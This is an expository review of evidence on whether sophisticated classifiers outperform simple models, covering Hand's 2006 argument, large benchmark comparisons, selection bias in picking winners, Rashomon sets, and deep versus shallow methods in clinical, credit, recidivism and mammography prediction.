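Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that sophisticated classifiers had brought less practical progress than people thought, because simple models make most of the gains. One of Hand's illustrations is a regression in which every input has a correlation $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with every other input. After $d$ inputs, the unexplained share of the variance is

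$$V(d) = 1-\frac{d\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}$$

If every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and with each other input, the first input reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 100% to 75%, the second to 67% and the third to 62.5%. With ten inputs, 55% is still unexplained. Each new input is as informative on its own as the first, but it mostly repeats information from the others.

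Hand then took ten datasets at random from a large collection of published results and compared the lowest published error on each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that draws straight boundaries between classes. The table lists nine of the datasets in order of lowest error. The last column is the linear method's improvement over always predicting the most common class, as a share of the best method's improvement.

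| Dataset | Lowest published error | Linear error | Difference in points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 1.4% | 8.3% | 6.9 | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 2.6% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 96% |
| House votes | 2.7% | 4.6% | 1.9 | 95% |
| DNA splice sites | 3.3% | 5.7% | 2.4 | 95% |
| Satellite images | 8.5% | 16.0% | 7.5 | 89% |
| Heart disease | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Vehicle outlines | 14.5% | 21.6% | 7.1 | 88% |
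| Pima diabetes | 19.8% | 22.1% | 2.3 | 85% |
| LED digits | 26.5% | 26.5% | 0.0 | 100% |

The tenth dataset, Waveform, has a listed error of 0.35%, which must be a mistake. Waveform is artificial, and its lowest possible error is about 14%.

The difference doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. It is small on the two hardest datasets, as the hypothesis predicts. The LED data are simulated readings of a faulty digit display, and no method can get below about 26% error, so the linear method has reached the limit. But image segmentation has the lowest error and one of the widest differences. The three datasets with wide differences all come from images, which suggests that the kind of structure matters more than the level of difficulty, though nine datasets are too few to establish this.

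The last column overstates how well the linear method would serve some users. On image segmentation, it achieves 91% of the possible gain but makes six times as many errors as the best method. Hand acknowledges this but argues that differences of a few percentage points may vanish in practice because the data change.

Hand compared a decision tree with a linear discriminant on a British bank's records of two-year personal loans from 1993 to 1997. Both were trained on every second customer among the first 5,000 and tested on other customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. That is roughly when the bank could first have used either model, since it had to wait two years to learn which customers repaid. One example with one tree doesn't show that complex models generally lose accuracy faster than simple ones.

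In *Comment* (2006), the statistician Jerome Friedman accepted most of Hand's premises but did not see how they made the advances "largely illusionary". In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and conceded that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for one of Friedman's examples, a zip code classifier, where the data probably change little over time. Holte had earlier found that a rule using a single column was only about 3 points less accurate than a full decision tree on most datasets. In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), Holte added more evidence of diminishing returns but described an exception to Hand's argument, a way to compare classifiers when the class proportions and the costs of errors are unknown.

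Hand thought that datasets on which simple models fail, such as checkerboards, were exceedingly rare in real life. This has held up fairly well for tabular data but not for photographs. On ImageNet, deep networks are about 20 percentage points more accurate than models that use hand-designed features.

### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

The largest comparison of this kind is *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014). It covers 179 classifiers and 121 datasets, nearly all from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. It predates XGBoost and pretrained networks, so its ranking is out of date, but it still shows how much scores vary.

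The top-ranked random forest had an average accuracy of 82.0%, which was 4.9 points below the 86.9% average for the best classifier on each dataset. The forest came first on only 12 datasets, but its accuracy was more than 90% of the best on 102 datasets and more than 95% of the best on about 86. The 90% standard is lenient, because when the best model is 90% accurate, a model that is 81% accurate just meets it despite making almost twice as many errors.

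The runner-up, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, beat the forest on 55 datasets, lost on 56 and tied on 10. When the forest won, its average margin was 3.5 points, and when it lost, the average margin was 2.5. Two methods with nearly identical averages can therefore differ by several points on a typical dataset, in either direction.

Linear discriminant analysis averaged 77.0% accuracy, and always predicting the most common class averaged 49.2%. The linear method's gain over that baseline was about 85% of the forest's, but only about 74% of the gain of the best classifier on each dataset. The 74% figure is lower than the one in any row of Hand's table, although the best of 179 scores is also more inflated by chance.

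On the image segmentation data, the forest reached only 34% of the best accuracy. Forests usually do well on that dataset, so a data-handling error is a more likely cause than a real weakness. A single failed run can greatly exaggerate the spread, which is a good reason to also check the gap between the best and the median method.

The test scores are also slightly too high. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues chose each method's settings by training on one half of a dataset and scoring on the other. They then ran cross-validation on the whole dataset, so the test cases had already influenced the settings.

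### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher compares them on 500 validation cases. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}} = 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent winner will score about 82.8%. It looks 2.8 points better than it is, even though nobody did anything wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, and the last column gives the spread that chance alone would produce.

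| Validation cases | Standard error | Winner's overestimate | Spread due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Real models usually make many of the same mistakes because they are tested on the same cases, and this reduces the overestimate. If the correlation between any two scores is $c$, the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$, so with 500 cases a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.4 points.

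If all the models are equally good, the only harm in picking the one that scored highest by luck is a false expectation of its accuracy, which a fresh test set will correct. Missing a better model does more harm. If one of the ten has a true accuracy of 81% and the other nine 80%, then with 500 cases and independent errors, the better model will score highest only about one time in five.

In the comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, about half the datasets have fewer than 600 rows. If all 179 classifiers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score on 600 cases would be about 4 percentage points too high by chance. That is close to 4.9 points, the random forest's average shortfall from the best classifier on each dataset. The assumptions exaggerate the effect, since many of the classifiers are near-copies and many are clearly worse. But some of the shortfall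 must be due to chance, and the same applies to the "lowest published error" in Hand's table.

Chance also makes the hypothesis about the spread harder to test. Label noise shrinks the true differences between models, but it moves accuracy towards 50%, where the standard error is largest. The measured spread on a small, noisy dataset can therefore be wide even when the true spread is almost zero. The narrowing caused by noise should be visible only with large test sets.

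### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dataset's properties can predict which method will work best on it. They used only intrinsically interpretable models, whose workings a person can read. They took 137 regression and 79 two-class datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, excluding those tagged as synthetic. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, trying up to 50 settings, and trained more than 700,000 models in total.

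The nine regression methods were:

- four linear or nearly linear models: ordinary linear regression, lasso (which drops weak inputs), a generalised linear model, and a lasso with squares, products and sometimes cubes of the inputs
- two additive models, which add up a separate learned curve for each column: the explainable boosting machine (EBM), built from boosted trees, and IGANN, built from small neural networks
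- decision trees, nearest neighbours and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula

The seven classification methods were logistic regression, both additive models, ordinary decision trees, GOSDT (which searches for the best small tree), nearest neighbours and naive Bayes (which treats the inputs as independent within each class).

The regression results showed a clear order, with the EBM ranked best on average, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and the polynomial lasso, and then the other models. However, the scores of the EBM and symbolic regression did not differ significantly. The order mostly held in a harder test, in which Billa and colleagues trained the models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter, although the polynomial lasso and decision trees did worse relative to the other models.

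In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes clearly behind, while the other five algorithms overlapped. Splitting the datasets by size, class balance or nearest-neighbour error did not produce a stable ranking either. The only clear pattern was that logistic regression ranked higher, and ordinary decision trees lower, when a single column separated the classes well.

Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest on the meta-features, the numbers that describe each dataset, to predict the methods' average performance and the performance gap between each pair of methods.

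| Prediction from meta-features | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a dataset | R squared 0.64 | R squared 0.28 |
| Difference between two methods | better than a constant guess, except for very similar methods | rarely better than a constant guess |

The most useful meta-features in regression were the strongest correlation between one column and the outcome, the error of a linear fit and the error of a nearest-neighbour fit. The numbers of rows and columns had little effect on a dataset's difficulty, but they did affect how the algorithms ranked. Symbolic regression did very well on small samples but less well on larger ones. Tripling its time limit on ten large datasets made almost no difference. Its formulas stayed short however much data there was, so the decline is probably due to its strong bias towards simple formulas.

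Billa and colleagues suggest that classification is so much less predictable because performance depends on exactly where the boundary falls between overlapping classes. The metric can't be the main reason, because the pattern was almost the same with the Brier score, which uses the predicted probabilities themselves. A score based only on class labels does hide some differences. If the true probability is 90%, for example, predictions of 60% and 95% give the same label. The smaller number of classification datasets may also contribute, and so may the label itself, since a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a number.

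Their plot of the range from worst to best method on each dataset shows wide ranges in regression and narrower ones in classification. Part of that contrast comes from the scales. R squared has no lower limit, so one bad extrapolation can stretch the range, whereas the F-score they used for classification stays between 0 and 1.

The hypothesis holds up well for easy regression datasets, where all the methods scored about the same when one column was highly correlated with the outcome. It is less certain for noisy ones. When nearest-neighbour error was high, nearly all methods scored lower by similar amounts, which Billa and colleagues attribute to noise. Pure noise should also bring the scores closer together, since it multiplies every R squared by the same fraction. But nearest-neighbour error reflects both noise and fine structure, as N3 does in classification, so it doesn't isolate the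 effect of noise.

The more expressive methods and the methods that search for compact models also took longer to train. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to find.

### Predicting whether networks beat trees

Meta-features seemed to predict the winner in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets* (Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik, 2024), which compared 20 methods on 57 regression and 54 classification tables. Between the two main families, tree ensembles had the best model on 74 tables and neural networks on 37. Shmuel and colleagues trained a model to predict from these meta-features which family would win, and it was right 86.1% of the time, with an AUC of 0.78.

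The 86.1% covers only the 36 tables on which the two families differed significantly. Trees won on 25 of these, so always answering "trees" would be right 69.4% of the time. The model got 31 right, six more than always answering "trees" would. With so few tables, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%. Shmuel and colleagues also searched extensively for good settings on these tables, which makes selection error likely. Their reported F-score of 0.61 doesn't fit the other figures, because with 11 network wins and five mistakes it would have to be at least 0.71. Averaging over cross-validation folds might explain the mismatch.

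A user with a new table would also not know in advance whether it is among the roughly one third of tables for which the choice of method matters. None of the 20 methods was a pretrained network, so the prediction does not cover all the methods that now compete.

Shmuel and colleagues found that networks did relatively better on tables with few rows. But when they cut ten large tables to 1,000 rows, trees still did best on eight and networks on two, the same split as on the full tables. Networks may therefore do better on small tables for reasons other than size. The choice of error metric mattered more. On the regression tables, one automated network system placed first 6 times by root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, and 15 times by mean absolute error.

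Shmuel and colleagues found that heavy tails favoured neural networks, whereas McElfresh and colleagues had found that they favour boosted trees. Shmuel and colleagues measured tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a column's standardised deviations, usually with 3 subtracted. Their only explanation for the result is that deep learning is known to excel on long-tailed distributions.

The contradiction probably comes from how the later study measured kurtosis. Kurtosis minus 3 can't be lower than −2, but the lowest value in the study's data is −2,712, so at least some of the values are wrong. One of its prediction formulas multiplies kurtosis by 0.005 inside a logistic function, so that value would divide the odds of a network winning by nearly a million. The evidence is also weak, because kurtosis had a p-value of 0.024 in a regression with 18 predictors, where chance alone would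 produce about one result below 0.05. The two studies also used different tables and different definitions of winning. The earlier result is better supported, because Jeffares and colleagues found evidence for a mechanism behind it.

Bulut and Dönmez (2026), in *Meta-Learning Analysis of Deep Neural Network Architectures on Diverse Numeric Datasets*, predicted a network's accuracy instead of which algorithm would be most accurate. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, both untuned, on 296 two-class datasets. Six meta-features were enough to predict the convolutional network's accuracy with a correlation of 0.96 and an average error of 2.0 points. For the transformer, the figures were 0.92 and 2.7 points.

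Two of the meta-features do most of the work. L2 is the training error of a linear classifier. For N1, one joins all the cases into a network of links with the shortest total length, then divides the number of links between different classes by the number of cases. For the convolutional network,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.983 - 0.529\,L2 - 0.264\,N1 + \text{four small terms}$$

On a dataset about liver disorders, L2 is 0.42 and N1 is 0.574. The two main terms lower the network's estimated accuracy to 61%, and the smaller terms raise it to 64.3%. The network's actual accuracy was 63.8%.

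The formulas predict difficulty well, but they can't be used to decide whether to use deep learning, because Bulut and Dönmez tested no shallow method as an alternative. Their best predictor is the error of a shallow method, so the main finding is that networks are less accurate on datasets where a linear classifier is also less accurate. The formulas are also too imprecise to choose between the two networks. On eight of the ten examples they list, the networks' accuracies differ by less than 2.5 points, which is about the size of the prediction error.

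The strong correlation may not conflict with the R squared of 0.28 that Billa and colleagues found for classification, because the two studies predicted different scores, and Billa and colleagues did not include a linear classifier's error among their meta-features for classification. The best predictor of one algorithm's performance on a dataset seems to be another algorithm's performance on the same data. Getting that predictor requires running an algorithm, so the user might as well cross-validate the algorithms under consideration.

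### Why many models score alike

Hand describes an old observation called the flat maximum effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten standardised inputs, and every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. Any set of positive weights then gives a score that correlates at least 0.91 with the simple average of the inputs, so carefully optimising the weights hardly matters.

Researchers now describe this situation with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models $F$ with measured error $\hat L$, best model $\hat f$ and a small margin $\theta$, the set is

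$$R_\theta = \{f\in F : \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

Suppose a blood test gives values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and patients above 53.7 are ill. The model class is every possible cutoff. Moving the cutoff 1 away from 53.7 mislabels 1% of patients, so the Rashomon set, which allows errors up to 2 percentage points above the lowest, runs from 51.7 to 55.7. Its Rashomon ratio is 4%, the share of all cutoffs that it contains. If random errors flip a share $r$ of the labels, moving the cutoff by 1 raises the measured error by only $1-2r$ percentage points, so the set widens.

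| Share of labels flipped | Cutoffs within 2 points of the best | Rashomon ratio | Multiples of ten in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.7–55.7 | 4% | none |
| 20% | 50.4–57.0 | 7% | none |
| 30% | 48.7–58.7 | 10% | 50 |
| 40% | 43.7–63.7 | 20% | 50 and 60 |

Once the set of near-optimal cutoffs is wide enough, a doctor can choose one that is easy to remember and lose almost no measured accuracy. When at least 30% of labels are flipped, the set spans at least 10 units, so it must contain a multiple of ten. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) proved more generally that a Rashomon set must include at least one simple model if it contains a large enough region and the simple models are spread densely enough through the larger class.

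The Rashomon set of a complicated model class is hard to measure, so one proposed practical check is to run several different learning algorithms on the dataset. If they score about the same, the set is probably large, and searching for a simple, accurate model is probably worthwhile.

That check is suggestive but doesn't prove anything, because algorithms can tie for other reasons. Five convolutional networks may score alike on photographs even though no short formula comes close, so the comparison has to include methods with different biases. On layered data without helpful correlations, every method stays near chance, so a useless constant prediction does as well as any of them. And with 100 test cases, the test may be too small to detect a difference.

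In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin asked why Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular data in lending, health care and criminal justice. Their answer is that noisy labels make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models generalise worse. An analyst who uses cross-validation will notice this and move to a simpler class of models, where good models make up a larger share.

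So on noisy data, a narrow spread means that a simple model loses little accuracy compared with the others, though all of them may be inaccurate. Models with the same accuracy can also classify the same person differently. Semenova and colleagues found that models in the Rashomon set tend to disagree more as label noise increases. In the blood-test example with 40% of labels flipped, cutoffs of 43.7 and 63.7 have the same measured error but classify one patient in five differently.

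## What deep learning has added in medicine, credit and criminal justice

Deep learning's gains over simpler methods have usually been small or negative on datasets that describe each patient, borrower or defendant in a few dozen columns. Different models tend to score alike on these tables, which leaves little room for improvement. The gains are larger but less consistent on long medical records, and largest on images. Those on records are also harder to interpret, because the deep method often had information that the shallow one lacked.

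### Small clinical tables

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with more flexible methods for predicting a yes-or-no medical outcome. Most of the studies were small, with medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and only 8 cases of the rarer outcome per predictor.

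The studies contained 282 usable comparisons of AUC. Christodoulou and colleagues checked each for five possible sources of bias, such as a flawed validation procedure or different predictors for the two methods. They then averaged the difference in $\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$. On this scale, a given difference corresponds to a smaller change in AUC as scores approach 1. The last column of the table converts the result back to AUC, assuming the logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

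| Comparisons | Number | Average lead of the flexible method (95% interval) | AUC of the flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

The flexible methods were ahead only in comparisons that may have been unfair. The interval for the fair comparisons still includes true differences of up to about 3 points in either direction.

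The review is weak evidence about deep learning, because few of the studies used it. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer and only three clearly used more. The method most often compared with logistic regression was a single decision tree, which did worse than the other flexible methods. Christodoulou and colleagues also excluded predictions from images, signals and other high-dimensional data. They mainly showed that curved boundaries and interactions between columns add little on small clinical tables. With so few cases per predictor, the flexible methods' higher estimation error could have cancelled any gain from their flexibility.

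Flexible methods can do better than logistic regression on intensive-care data. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) predicted in-hospital deaths among neurocritical care patients and tested the models on a separate multi-hospital database. On that database, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.754. LightGBM, which uses boosted trees, scored 0.047 higher (0.801), and a neural network only 0.013 higher (0.767). Even with LightGBM, about 70% of the patients flagged as likely to die survived.

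### Pretrained networks on clinical tables

Pretrained networks lead the general benchmarks for tabular data, but their record on clinical data is mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared one such network, TabPFN v2.5, with twelve established models on twelve yes-or-no prediction tasks, most of them about cancer. The datasets had between 788 and 139,528 patients and between 15 and 1,877 columns. TabPFN was ahead of the best established model on two tasks and behind on ten, and most of the differences were at most 0.02 in AUC. Boosted trees were the best established model on eleven of the twelve. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best established model.

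TabPFN's ten losses make it look worse than it was, because on each task it was compared with whichever of the twelve models scored highest. The differences were small, and their size is more informative than the number of losses. Five of the twelve tasks also came from one cancer registry in São Paulo, so they are not independent tests. Shaktah and colleagues note that TabPFN could not make full use of the largest datasets, a limit that the later TabPFN-3 has relaxed.

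Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier clinical studies that compared TabPFN with other models. By their count, TabPFN did best in seven, established methods did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

Which model performs best can also depend on the hospital. Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, tested six models on seven tasks with rare outcomes. Some tasks used a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to one Boston hospital, and the rest used about 200,000 intensive-care stays at many American hospitals. Two pretrained networks, TabPFN v2.6 and TabICL, ranked best on the emergency visits, while XGBoost, a tree model, consistently led on the intensive-care stays. TabNet, a deep network trained from scratch, lost the most accuracy as the classes became less balanced. Brima and Atemkeng used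 tuning and class weights for the tree models but not for the pretrained networks, so this comparison may understate what pretrained networks can do.

### Who will repay a loan

Credit scoring is the best-studied case outside medicine. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) compared ten classifiers on ten consumer-loan datasets. It ranked them by AUC, two other measures of predictive quality and estimated profit to the lender. The table gives each classifier's average rank across the four measures, where 1 is best.

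| Classifier | Average rank |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 3.1 |
| Random forest | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression | 3.9 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 3.9 |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 6.6 |
| Deep belief networks (an older design), one to five layers | 8.7 to 9.2 |

Deeper versions of the same network ranked lower than shallower ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. The deep belief networks earned no extra profit on the three datasets where defaults were rarest.

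Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so Gunnarsson and colleagues also estimated the probability that XGBoost beats logistic regression by more than 0.01 in AUC. That probability was only 57.8%. Logistic regression is usually close behind, but on one dataset, HMEQ, the tree ensembles and the three-layer network were considerably better. Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that HMEQ contains nonlinear effects or interactions that a linear model misses.

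Schmitt (2022), in *Deep Learning vs. Gradient Boosting*, also found that boosted trees tended to do better than deep learning on three credit datasets. In the more recent credit study described earlier, pretrained deep learning models did better than boosted trees, though only narrowly on large samples.

### Who will commit another crime

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with much simpler models on records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, which has 137 variables available, predicted new offences within two years with 65.4% accuracy, and a logistic regression on seven variables reached 66.6%. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression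 on only two variables, age and number of previous convictions, performed almost identically to COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online, whose average accuracy was 62%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

More complicated algorithms never improved on the two-variable model. Farid's explanation, in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), was that "there's no signal" left to find. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result for six types of crime over two time spans. Several models that a person can read, some short enough to write as a simple table, predicted as well as black-box models and better than COMPAS.

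These results apply to the columns that courts usually record. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied 982 women and 1,649 men in low-security treatment facilities in the American Midwest. Between 22% and 25% of them returned to prison within three years. The columns recorded before entry predicted who returned with an AUC only slightly above 0.5, barely better than chance.

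As part of their therapy, the residents had also sent each other more than 200,000 short written messages praising or correcting behaviour. Nath and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn the messages into lists of numbers. Predictions based on these numbers had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.72. A logistic regression that drops weak inputs was enough for the final prediction, so the deep network was needed mainly to represent the text.

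This is one of the largest gains in any of these fields, but it combines new information with a new method. The messages cover the residents' time in the facility, whereas the columns only include information up to their arrival. A word-count model given the same messages would show how much of the improvement requires a language model. Either way, the outcome was more predictable than it had appeared from the columns alone. Irreducible error depends on the inputs, so a richer record of the same people can lower it even when a more complicated model of the old columns can't.

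### Sepsis and hourly measurements

A hospital patient's record is a sequence of measurements and events, but researchers often reduce it to a table of averages and recent values before fitting a model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Boosted trees were the main method in 44 of them, and six used deep learning.

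In *Does Deep Learning REALLY Outperform Non-deep Machine Learning for Clinical Prediction*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared three deep networks with seven shallow methods. Their data covered 40,336 intensive-care patients, of whom 7.3% developed sepsis, and included 34 vital signs and laboratory values recorded hourly. The deep networks received the hourly series, while the shallow methods received only summary statistics of each series, such as its maximum, average and standard deviation. The table shows some of the results on 4,033 test patients. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

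| Model | Input | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | hourly series | 0.924 | 66% | 72% |
| Transformer | hourly series | 0.909 | 58% | 65% |
| InceptionTime (convolutional) | hourly series | 0.907 | 64% | 74% |
| Random forest | summaries | 0.750 | 51% | 83% |
| XGBoost | summaries | 0.746 | 50% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | summaries | 0.631 | 27% | 85% |

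The gap of 17 points in AUC is very large for clinical tabular data. It does not show up in accuracy, because the temporal network and the random forest were both right about 96% of the time. If the test set had the same share of sepsis cases as the whole dataset, the network found about 44 more of the 293 cases than the forest did and raised about 47 more false alarms.

It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the networks. Summary statistics discard the order of events, so a random forest trained on them cannot distinguish a rising heart rate from a falling one. Adding columns for recent values and trends would restore some of that information. Liao and colleagues also padded every series to the same length with a special value, which gives the networks each patient's length of stay, and that may itself help predict sepsis. A similar gap in predicting sex from brain scans mostly disappeared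 once the linear model received a richer input.

Liao and colleagues also trained each model on between 100 and 36,303 patients. With few patients, the deep networks did no better than the shallow methods, and they needed thousands to pull clearly ahead. More data helped the networks most, helped the tree methods less and made no difference to the remaining shallow methods. These measurements match the learning curves expected when a shallow method has high approximation error. The fitted formula is less useful, because Liao and colleagues modelled every score as

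$$y = 100 + b_1x^{b_2}$$

where $x$ is the number of patients. With a negative $b_2$, the curve approaches 100% for every method, so the formula leaves no room for approximation error or irreducible error.

### Whole medical histories

A health record over several years is a long list of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. The standard shallow approach counts how often each code occurs, perhaps separately for recent and older periods, and gives the counts to boosted trees or logistic regression. This resembles a word-count model of text. The deep approach pretrains a network on the histories of many patients, often by having it predict what comes next, and then adapts it to predict a particular outcome.

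EHRSHOT, a public benchmark, contains the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces the benchmark's results for CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on the records of other Stanford patients, and for three shallow methods. The table gives the AUC in percent. The hospital outcomes are transfer to intensive care, a long stay and readmission within 30 days.

| Task | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
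|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outcomes, average of three | 82.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 71.9 |
| New diagnoses, average | 70.7 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 81.3 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 85.6 |
| Coeliac disease | 55.7 | 72.3 | 63.9 | 75.8 |

The pretrained network leads by 5 points on hospital outcomes and trails logistic regression by 4 on new diagnoses. The diagnosis scores are noisier, because diseases such as coeliac disease are rare in the sample. The results may also reflect a real difference between the tasks. A hospital stay depends on a patient's overall condition, which many codes reflect together, while a few specific codes may point to a particular disease. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) compares methods based on simple counts with transformers and language models, and finds that the simpler methods still perform well.

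Newer and larger networks have done better at predicting disease. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) compared XGBoost with two pretrained networks, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR. MOTOR predicted breast, colorectal, lung, pancreatic and liver cancer better three years before diagnosis than XGBoost did one year before, even when XGBoost also had data on drugs and procedures. CEHR-GPT predicted about as well at three years as XGBoost did at one. Two extra years of warning could help a screening programme a lot, but how much depends on how many healthy people the model also flags.

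*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports gains over XGBoost and LightGBM in predicting chronic diseases of more than 10% on American data and more than 30% on NHIRD, Taiwan's national insurance database. The gains are in the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true cases near the top of its list. A version with 2.4 billion parameters found more cases than one with 160 million. Pretraining on medical codes worked better than fine-tuning general language models on records written out as text.

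A deep network's advantage may appear only when it is used at a new hospital. *DeLLiriuM* (2025) predicted delirium in intensive care with a language model that reads structured records as text. On patients from the hospital system that supplied its training data, the model's AUC was 84.8%, against 84.1% for CatBoost, a difference well within the margin of error. On patients from other American hospitals, it scored 82.5% and CatBoost 77.2%. An ordinary neural network did worse than both at these hospitals, at 71.7%, so depth alone does not make a model work well at new hospitals. One plausible explanation for the language model's advantage is that reading "low blood pressure" as text makes it less dependent on how one hospital codes its data.

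The order of events in a medical history may matter less for prediction than the sequential format of the data suggests. *Generic medical concept embedding and time decay* (2022) used insurance claims from about 69 million people and compared methods on ten prediction tasks. Neural networks beat tree methods, but transformers and recurrent networks, which process events in sequence, did no better than simpler networks. The paper suggests that events in a medical history constrain each other less than words in a sentence do. If so, much of the gain over tree methods comes from learning which medical codes have similar meanings and how quickly old events lose relevance.

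### Health costs and complicated patients

Results for predicting health costs differ in a similar way with the size and richness of the data. Langenberger, Schulte and Groene (2023), in *The application of machine learning to predict high-cost patients*, trained four methods on the claims of 20,984 insured people in Germany and tested them on 21,146 records from the following year. A random forest predicted high-cost patients best, ahead of a neural network. Drewe-Boss, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning for prediction of population health costs*, used data on 1.4 million insured Germans, and their deep network outperformed ridge regression, a linear method, and existing cost models. The two studies also differ in method and in what they predicted, so sample size may not explain the different results. *Boosting predictive power thoughtfully* (2025) compared sample sizes directly,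 for patients with multiple sclerosis or breast cancer. XGBoost and deep networks did no better than traditional cost models in small samples but outperformed them in larger ones.

Lee and colleagues (2026) found that deep learning clearly improved cost forecasts from long sequences of records, while tree methods remained highly competitive on tables that describe a single period. They propose a "Complexity-Performance Hypothesis" that deep learning performs better mainly when the model's capacity is well matched to the complexity of the data. The hypothesis is reasonable but hard to refute in this form, because if a deep network fails on complex data, one can always say that its capacity was poorly matched. Testing it properly requires a measure of complexity that researchers calculate before they see the scores.

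Morid and Sheng (2025), in *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, came closer to this by sorting patients by how complicated their records were. They used American insurance claims from two groups of about 111,000 and 134,000 people. Insurers need cost forecasts because some American plans receive a fixed yearly amount per patient and lose money on patients whose costs they underestimate.

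Costs are especially hard to predict for patients with several serious chronic conditions. Such a patient may see an oncologist, a physical therapist and a social worker on the same day, and the resulting claims list dozens of codes without showing their order or how the visits are connected. Morid and Sheng therefore built deep networks with a separate channel for each type of code and cost, which learn a representation of each type before combining them. Compared with the best single-channel models, these networks reduced average prediction errors by 23%, overpayments by 16.4% and underpayments by 19.3%.

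The improvement was larger for high-need patients and for patients whose records were more varied, as measured by an entropy index that does not depend on a doctor's judgement of how ill they are. This supports the idea that a better-designed network helps more with complicated records. However, the 23% figure comes from comparing two ways of organising the input, so it does not measure the performance gap between deep and shallow methods. Predictions for high-cost patients also have more error to begin with, so the groups are best compared by the percentage reduction in each group's original error.

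### Mammograms

No shallow method competes seriously with deep networks in breast-cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose detection results were published in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a deep network. The network selected the images that needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the network's support and 5.0 without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%.

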